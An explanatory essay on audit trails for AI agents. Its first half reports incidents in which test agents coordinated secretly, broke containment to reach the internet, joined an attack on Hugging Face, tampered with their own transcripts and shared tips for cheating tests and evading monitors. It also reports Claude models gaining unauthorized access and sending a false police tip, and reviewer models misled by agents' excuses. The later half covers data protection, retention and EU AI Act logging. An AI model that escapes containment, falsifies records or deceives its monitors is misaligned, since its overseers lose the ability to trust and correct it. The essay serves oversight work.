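Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. It came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified the agents and the message board but decided to let the test continue. OpenAI admits that even after the crash in July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. A better audit trail would have made little difference to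 the decision to continue the test, but a written rule to stop it after any unauthorized communication between agents would probably have made more.

The repair on July 6 shows that fixing one flaw may not be enough to contain agents. OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But less than two days after the rebuild, an agent reached the internet by another route. The agents still had impossible tasks, a shared service and plenty of time. A useful test would have checked whether an agent could reach the internet by any route, and would have run for as long as the agents did.

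OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning text and actions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This directly addresses what went wrong on June 27. OpenAI also calculates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on incidents the designers had never seen would be.

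### How METR investigated

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in API credits, which paid for running OpenAI's models on the data.

The investigators worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To test its coverage, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded from this that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the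 agents' activity on the board.

Some of the transcripts were false in places. The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that agents had experimented with making their records show something other than what they had done. All of these cases were small, obvious tests. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, because a fully successful forgery would leave no evidence.

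OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, unless the graders and monitors read a different copy. If they do, that copy would have been better for the investigation. Either way, the agents could affect something that investigators treated as a record, which a recorder outside their reach is meant to prevent.

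#### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues disclose several weaknesses in their work. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some messages had gone through other channels. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control over its systems to edit the board fairly easily. The investigators think material changes are unlikely, but they did not have the transcripts from that day.

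OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' behavior. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not assess why OpenAI let the test continue after June 27. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning, while their private report had used more than 100. They state that, apart from redactions they describe, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

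Informal pressure may matter as much. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them.

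The broad account is still well supported, because the board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own findings agree on it. The exact percentages are less certain. For example, an automated search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

Terms of access vary widely, even for the same investigators. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers who have only the company's report can test only whether its argument is coherent. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to examine a set of Anthropic's own incidents, with access to staff and to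 transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### The German wiki

Investigators with no access can still learn something. For about two months in 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming, to swap tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to Nolan.

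A wiki keeps a public history of its edits, so the researchers could see what the agents had written, but not who ran them. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can register a name like that. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, which suggested to the researchers that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down.

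OpenAI confirmed that they were right about whose agents these were, but only after Reuters had published the story, and it did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. That date matters because the wiki episode came before the attack on Hugging Face. It can't be determined from an edit history, but it probably could be from OpenAI's own logs, alerts and staff messages. The Nightingale researchers had to infer what the company knew from the timing of web traffic, whereas investigators in the Hugging Face case had 1,300 transcripts, so they could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them and read the agents' reasons for writing them.

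### Searching for incidents nobody has reported

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went through the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. No alert had led the company to these cases, which it found only because it had kept the transcripts and decided to review them.

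Anthropic had used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

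Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but proves little. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

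One of the forms was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it wrote that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on October 7.

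The instructions probably contributed a lot to the delay. They barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. A monitor that looks for broken rules would have had no obvious rule to apply. Anthropic was also searching mainly for break-ins that summer, and a single web form does not resemble one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police already had a record of the tip, marked as spam among the website's submissions, but found it only after Anthropic told them. Nobody at either organization had a reason to look earlier. A daily list of every form Claude had sent to an outside website would have given someone at Anthropic a reason to check, and a short program could produce that list without judging whether any form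 was harmful.

### AI systems that review other AI systems

People can't read records on this scale. Many of METR's transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they write that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents.

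GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not notice it deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule this out. They did find ordinary errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The reviewing model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent look at the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

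Anthropic found a similar fault when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in their July report, which relied on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. They withdrew that interpretation after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Both human and automated reviewers can give a model's reasoning text too much weight.

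Having a model judge its own conversations can work well for some purposes, though it seems to invite this problem. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for misuse by the user as soon as it has replied. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the text. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

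If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, a system that caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 780 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. That is acceptable for a first filter if a better check follows it. The 78% also measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't account for misuse that both systems miss. A model also has less incentive to misreport when it judges a user's intentions than when it judges its own work.

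#### Reducing shared faults

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a record contains 200 violations and each of two reviewing models misses 10% of them. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss about 2. If they miss the same violations, together they will miss 20, and the second review will have caught nothing new. It therefore makes sense to use a model from another developer, although models trained on much the same text probably share some faults. For factual questions, such as whether a search came before a payment, ordinary code is a better second reviewer than any model.

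People should read a random sample that includes cases the AI reviewer cleared, because checking only the flagged cases reveals false alarms but not misses. Suppose the reviewer clears 9,500 of 10,000 invoices, and a person who reads 300 of the cleared ones finds 3 violations. The best estimate is then about 95 missed violations, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 275. Wijk and colleagues tried to check their agents' work by hand but found it hard, partly because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

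The company can also test the reviewer by planting records that contain violations. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, it catches about 90% of violations of that kind. Planted cases are usually tidier than real ones, so the catch rate on real violations is likely to be lower. Some planted cases should include a persuasive excuse written by the offending agent, since such excuses are what have misled reviewers so far.

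### Internal audit

Internal auditors are company employees, but they report to the board or its audit committee instead of to the managers whose work they check. At the invoice company, the payments team would run the agent and answer its alerts, the compliance department would set the rules, and internal audit would test whether both do their jobs. Internal audit should not answer the alerts itself, because it would then have to audit its own work.

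Sampling closed alerts and asking why someone closed each one is one of the most useful things an auditor can do. OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have been a good candidate. Staff had found the cause, so the case may have looked finished, but an auditor could have asked who had the authority to stop the test and what would have led them to use it.

Internal auditors also follow up on corrections. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires them in its Global Internal Audit Standards to confirm that management has carried out the actions it agreed to. That check is not enough for AI agents. OpenAI did carry out its repair of July 6, but confirming this would not have helped. The auditor has to test whether the original problem can still happen.

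OpenAI submitted its corrections to an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board. Committees like these mostly see what managers bring them, whereas internal auditors can pull the records themselves. Internal auditors are still employees, and many will need technical help to read an agent's transcripts, so a serious incident should also involve outsiders. But they are well placed to write the planted test cases and keep them secret from engineers, who could otherwise tune the AI reviewer to find exactly those cases.

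## Keeping, disclosing and deleting records

Much of what a reviewer needs from the invoice agent's record could harm someone if it leaked. The record includes the home addresses and bank account details of suppliers who trade under their own names. The tool replies contain prices that a competitor would like to see, and a carelessly saved request can contain the bank password. One entry links Karim Textiles to a name on a sanctions list, which could drive customers away even if the firm is innocent. The company therefore has to manage the audit trail itself as a risk, but some measures that reduce this risk also make the trail weaker evidence.

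### How the GDPR applies to logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. A limited company's name is usually not personal data, but a sole trader's name is, and so is the name of M. Silva, who released the held payment.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, the company has to state why it collects the data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. If it keeps the log to test sanctions screening, it can't simply sell the payment histories to a credit agency.

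Data minimisation restricts the company to the data that the stated purpose requires. This is hard to apply to an audit trail, because the company has to record every case before it knows which ones will matter. It can at least check which audit question each field would help answer. A reviewer needs the supplier's address to compare it with the listed company's address, but probably doesn't need the rest of the email thread that the invoice arrived in.

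Storage limitation means deleting or anonymising data once the company no longer needs it and any compulsory retention period is over. The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, while EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep customer and transaction data for at least five years after the relationship ends.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A sanctioned supplier therefore can't use such a request to erase the evidence of an illegal payment.

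The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, covers hard-to-change records in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Under the guidelines, a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data or assume that it may keep data for as long as the chain exists, so it has to plan for deletion before it writes the first entry. Parts of the guidance don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself, although the board expects that its protective measures could be useful there too.

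Corrections are easier, because in some cases the EDPB accepts a later entry that cancels an earlier one, even though the earlier one stays visible. The invoice company could add an entry clearing Karim Textiles, and should make sure that anyone who opens the near match also sees the correction.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A hash chain seems to rule out deletion, because removing one entry breaks the link to the next. The usual solution is to keep the content outside the chain:

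1. The recorder strips out passwords and keys before it saves anything.
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and computes c = H(salt, content).
3. It writes c into the chain with the entry number, the time and the type of event, and stores the content and the salt elsewhere.
4. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the content and the salt, and adds an entry stating what it deleted and under which rule.

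The chain still verifies after the deletion. A reviewer can see that the agent ran a search at 10:02:15, but not which name it searched for. The deletion entry helps the reviewer tell routine deletion from the destruction of evidence. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar split, in which hashes and redacted summaries point to fuller logs with stricter access.

Backups complicate deletion, because copies of the content may be on dozens of disks and tapes. If the company encrypted the content first, it can destroy the key instead of finding and deleting every copy. If each supplier's content has a separate key, the company can handle one supplier's deletion request by destroying that key. But the EDPB points out that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and destroying the key only works if nobody has leaked it and nobody breaks the encryption later. The company should therefore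 still delete the encrypted copies it can reach.

Redacting data at capture is the safest measure for privacy because data that is never stored can't leak from the records. But redaction can't be undone, so it is best for things no auditor will need, such as passwords. A filter that removed every personal name would remove the name from the sanctions query, and a reviewer could no longer check whether the agent had searched for the right person.

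#### Why a hash can still be personal data

People can work out a hashed name by guessing, even though nobody can run a hash function backwards. If the company has 300 suppliers, anyone with the supplier list can hash all 300 names and see which result matches the one in the record. A 16-byte salt prevents this, because the guesser would also have to find the right salt among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

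The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data. The company still has the salt and the original, so it can link the hash to a person. Deleting the salt should remove the link, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function is still sound.

Salts also protect privacy in Merkle proofs. To prove to one supplier that its payment is in the log, the company gives it the hash of a neighboring entry. If that entry isn't salted, the supplier could uncover another supplier's details by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

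It is less clear whether a hash is personal data for someone who never had the salt. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the answer for pseudonymised data depends on whether the holder can realistically identify the people concerned. By that reasoning, the accountant who receives only a nightly root hash probably holds no personal data. The European Data Protection Board is consulting on new anonymisation guidelines, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026). In the meantime it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or hashed form, so a company that anchors its log publicly should publish only the root.

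#### Different periods for different records

The invoice company could combine these methods as follows. The periods are illustrative, except the ten years, which is how long companies subject to US sanctions rules must keep transaction records.

| Record | Protection | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | The recorder removes them | Never stored |
| Full prompts, supplier files, review screens | Encrypted, with one key per supplier | One year, or longer if someone disputes the payment |
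| Sanctions query, list version, reply, approval, bank reference | Encrypted, with access for few people | Ten years |
| Salted hashes and roots | In the chain, with roots held outside the company | As long as any record that depends on them |

After a year, the company deletes the exact text the model received, so it can no longer rerun a decision. It can still show whom the agent searched for and who approved the payment.

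### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A deletion schedule can also conflict with a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI had promised users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She got no clear answer, and on May 13 she ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order overrode its legal and contractual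 commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it had kept. Wang was not convinced that the deleted chats were like the ones OpenAI kept. She described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times' paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

Deleting chats can bias an estimate if the deleted chats differ from those that remain. Suppose users delete 10% of their chats, and 5% of the deleted chats reproduce an article but only 1% of the others do. A sample of the remaining chats would give a rate of 1%, when the true rate is 1.4%. An audit of any AI system has the same problem if the people involved can choose which records to delete.

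At a hearing on May 27, the judge said the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it a month later. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, under an agreement that the court approved in October. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to go on preserving data from certain accounts. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, which dates from April to September 2025.

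The publishers did get other logs. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats, which would have let it choose the evidence against itself. Wang had rejected that proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

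In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (ABC News (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also complain that redactions made the 20 million conversations unusable (Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", and in August it denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

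OpenAI's deletion policy already had an exception for data that the law required it to keep, but probably few users noticed it. A company should state any such exception prominently. It also needs a way to pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, as Maatman and colleagues recommend. This is especially important for a company that destroys encryption keys on a schedule, because it can't reverse a deletion if a court order arrives afterwards.

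### Zero-retention contracts

The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers.

An auditor of the invoice agent would lose the provider's copy, which could have confirmed what the harness recorded. The loss is limited, because OpenAI normally deletes ordinary API logs after 30 days anyway. Someone investigating a March payment in December would find no provider copy under either contract. The company therefore has to keep its own copy, and if its tracing software leaves out message content by default, no record of the messages will remain.

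A provider could sign a receipt containing the model version and salted hashes of the prompt and answer, return it with the answer, and keep nothing. The company using the model would store the receipt with the text, and an auditor could check that the two match. But the provider couldn't search old conversations for misuse or accidents, as Anthropic did when it looked for break-ins by its own models.

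### Who may see the record

Different readers need different parts of the record.

| Reader | What they need | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The company's reviewers | The cases assigned to them | The system records each time they open one |
| The model's provider | Prompts and answers connected with a fault | The company removes supplier details, and the provider deletes its copy afterwards |
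| A regulator | Records on the matter under investigation | The regulator's legal powers and duty of confidentiality |
| The affected person | Their own data and the basis of the decision | Other people's data and trade secrets |
| A court and the opposing party | Relevant evidence | De-identification and limits on further use |

A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, would have organizations define who can read, write and delete logs. Outsiders could receive logs only if they had permission and could guarantee secure storage and later deletion, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). Users may not expect outsiders to have access. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

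In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. It also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. If the invoice agent automatically held a sole trader's payment, the trader might be able to rely on this ruling, provided the delay was serious enough.

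In the other case, from 2023, a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his account. The court held that he could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, but generally not their names.

#### Monitoring workers

The record showing that Silva approved a payment in six seconds also shows how fast Silva works all day, when Silva takes breaks and how often Silva disagrees with the agent. A manager could easily use it to rank workers by performance. Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers or users.

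Ranking reviewers would also damage the evidence. Reviewers who know that fast approvals count against them can leave the screen open for a minute before clicking, and an auditor could then learn nothing from the approval times. If slow approvals count against them, they will read less.

The company can replace names with codes in routine reports and let internal audit look up a name only during an investigation. It should put in writing that it won't use the log to assess performance. In Germany it would also need the agreement of the works council, if it has one, because these councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. Some conflict with employees' privacy will remain, because an audit trail has to identify who approved a payment.

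### The cost of storage

A rough estimate for the invoice agent might look like this. The size of a structured entry comes from the tests of Agent Flight Recorder, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Structured entries | 11 entries of 512 bytes | 6 KB |
| Exact text sent to and from the model | 4 calls of 8,000 tokens, at 4 bytes a token | 128 KB |
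| Scanned invoice | One file | 300 KB |
| Review screens | One 500 KB image for 5% of payments | 25 KB |
| Total | | About 460 KB |

The records of 10,000 payments would take up 4.6 gigabytes. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them for seven years would cost about $9. The software that makes the records searchable and the people who read them each cost more.

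Real agent transcripts can be much longer. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens each, they would take up about 16 gigabytes and still cost less than 40 cents a month to store.

Storage gets expensive when a busy system saves the model's full input at every step. Suppose an agent calls its model 200 times per job while its context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens. Saving every input in full takes about 80 megabytes per job, because each one repeats nearly all of the text before it, while saving only the new text takes 0.8 megabytes. Storing the records of a million jobs would cost about $1,840 a month with full inputs and $18 with only the new text. If only the new text is saved, the recorder also has to save any point where the harness shortened the context, so that the inputs can be rebuilt.

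### Legal reasons to record less

Storage costs are therefore a weak reason for most companies to keep few records. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a commentary for businesses, says that opponents in trade-secret cases are likely to ask for prompt histories and outputs. It also describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a judge ruled in February 2026 that a defendant could not withhold documents he had made with a public AI tool. The documents were not privileged, even though he had later shared them with his lawyer. The commentary also recommends doing sensitive work only on tools with limited-retention terms. That is reasonable advice for protecting secrets, but a company that applied it to its payment agent would have less evidence when something went wrong.

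US court rules may also discourage logging. A federal court can penalize a party for losing electronic records it had a duty to preserve, and if the party destroyed them on purpose, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to that party. These penalties don't cover records that never existed, so a cautious lawyer might prefer an agent that logs little from the start, unless another law requires the log.

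Legal protection could change this incentive, and other fields have tried it. US aviation regulators waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A 2005 US law on patient safety lets hospitals keep their analyses of medical errors out of court, but doesn't protect the original patient records.

Proposals for AI have mostly had other aims. In June 2025, in response to the preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. That would help users, but a broad version could also hide what an agent did. The same month, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a bill to shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish documentation about their models. The bill would do little to encourage companies to log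 what their agents do.

The patient-safety law is probably the best template. Under a similar law, a company could investigate its agent's mistakes frankly because its report would stay out of court, while the queries, replies and approvals would remain available to anyone with a legal right to them. A privilege that also covered the original records would go too far, because it would have allowed the Post Office to withhold the audit data that cleared the subpostmaster in Lepton.

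## What laws and standards require

Some laws require companies to keep logs, even if their lawyers would prefer not to. The EU AI Act is the most important of these for AI systems, but its logging duties cover only some systems and do not apply until December 2027. Two older American rules, for drug makers and stockbrokers, protect records more strictly, although they were not written with AI in mind.

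### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Some are safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, shares the duties with the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system without this capability.

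The invoice agent is probably exempt from the Act's logging rule. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud, and it does not mention screening suppliers for sanctions. Because the Act sorts systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, many of the AI tools that firms use to manage their own risks fall outside the rule.

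#### Remote biometric identification

Article 12 prescribes specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist. The log has to include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

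This record resembles that of a sanctions search, except that the required minimum includes input data only when there was a match. A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and the record would help that person contest it. If the system misses a match, the required record contains no input data. This limit is defensible for face recognition, because keeping every unmatched face would create a database of passers-by. In a sanctions screen, the same rule would leave out the input data for the most dangerous error, a false "no match".

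#### How long the logs last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial firms can keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

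Six months is short compared with the time some errors take to surface. If the invoice company kept its logs only for the minimum period, it would delete the entries for a March payment by the end of September and learn in December that it had paid a sanctioned firm. A company that knows its errors take a year to surface can hardly call six months "appropriate", but it would have to decide that for itself. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives after the logs are deleted may be able to read how the system was designed and tested, but not what it did.

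Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may hold few logs or none, so its contract needs to give it access to the provider's logs.

#### The link to risk management

The Act connects the log to the risk management cycle through three other articles. Under Article 26, the deployer monitors the system and tells the provider about any risk it finds. Under Article 72, the provider collects and analyzes data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate and treat the risks that emerge from this data.

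Suppose an employer notices that its CV-screening system began rejecting far more applicants over 50 in May, and the log shows that a new version went live that month. The employer tells the provider, which looks for the same pattern among its other customers, revises its risk assessment and corrects the system. If the log didn't include the version, the provider would have to guess at the cause, and it might have little time because Article 73 generally allows providers no more than 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it.

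#### Protection against change

Article 12 does not mention tamper resistance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement may extend to the log, but it would not cover changes made by an administrator with a valid password.

The Help Net Security article, whose writer is building a tool for signing agent logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed. This goes too far, because an ordinary log that agrees with the bank's records is still decent evidence. The writer also expects any system of chained signatures to satisfy the aim of Article 12 if the key is outside the agent's reach. But signatures protect only the entries that exist, and Article 12 is mainly about which events need an entry, so a provider could sign every line of a log that left out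 the model version.

#### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect six days before that deadline. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those embedded in regulated products have until August 2, 2028. Both dates apply to the logging rule, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* confirms.

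A system already on the market before the new requirements take effect for it does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on an unchanged design may have to prove that nothing significant has changed, so it needs a good record of versions even if Article 12 does not yet apply to its system.

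### The two draft standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU AI Act. Without one, each provider has to decide which events are "relevant" and justify that decision to a regulator.

Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft, contains most of the technical content, and EN 18229-1, the European one, refers to the international draft and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to a 1991 agreement under which the international and European standards bodies avoid writing the same standard twice.

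ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to be used with a risk management system, and it makes risk the main criterion for what to log. The November 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires an organization to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to record. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry as follows.

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | What it might be for the invoice agent |
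|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | The sanctions search times out |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | Near matches become much rarer after a model change |
| Human oversight | Interventions and audits | A reviewer overrides a hold |

According to VDE's summary, the required information is mostly about errors: the code, message, severity and impact, and how the system handled the failure, including retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. Entries must also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy rules permit, user identifiers. These details would be useful to an investigator after a timeout, but less useful if the agent searched for the wrong company and got a normal reply, because no software would report an error.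 Whether the log contained the query would then depend on how the organization had applied the broader triggers for logging, such as user requests and their outcomes.

Under the draft, organizations need to keep only the logs that laws or regulators require for the long term, and they keep these in persistent storage with secure backups.

Under the draft, an organization must identify what integrity and confidentiality its logs need, and the logging functions must represent events accurately. But the organization chooses how to meet these requirements, and the recorder may be inside or outside the AI system. The draft would not by itself rule out a recorder that the agent could edit, although a sensible risk assessment should.

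The draft's documentation requirements are stricter. The provider must justify its criteria for relevant events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and specify what the system does in a failure, such as when the memory for logs is full. The draft lets the provider decide whether an agent should stop when its logging stops, but an auditor can at least find out what the provider decided and why.

EN 18229-1 covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use must explain. It also has special provisions for remote biometric identification. According to VDE, the standard distinguishes changes inside the system, such as to its data or performance, from changes around it, such as new users or a new environment.

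Neither standard appears to have been published by December 5, 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in the spring, and ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft. An earlier European schedule put publication in June 2027. EN 18229-1 is further behind. It went out for comment on May 28, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists July 27 as the close of voting. The committee still has to finish the text, and the Commission has to cite the standard before providers get the legal benefit of following it. With the first deadline about a year away, providers should probably start from the drafts and expect to make changes.

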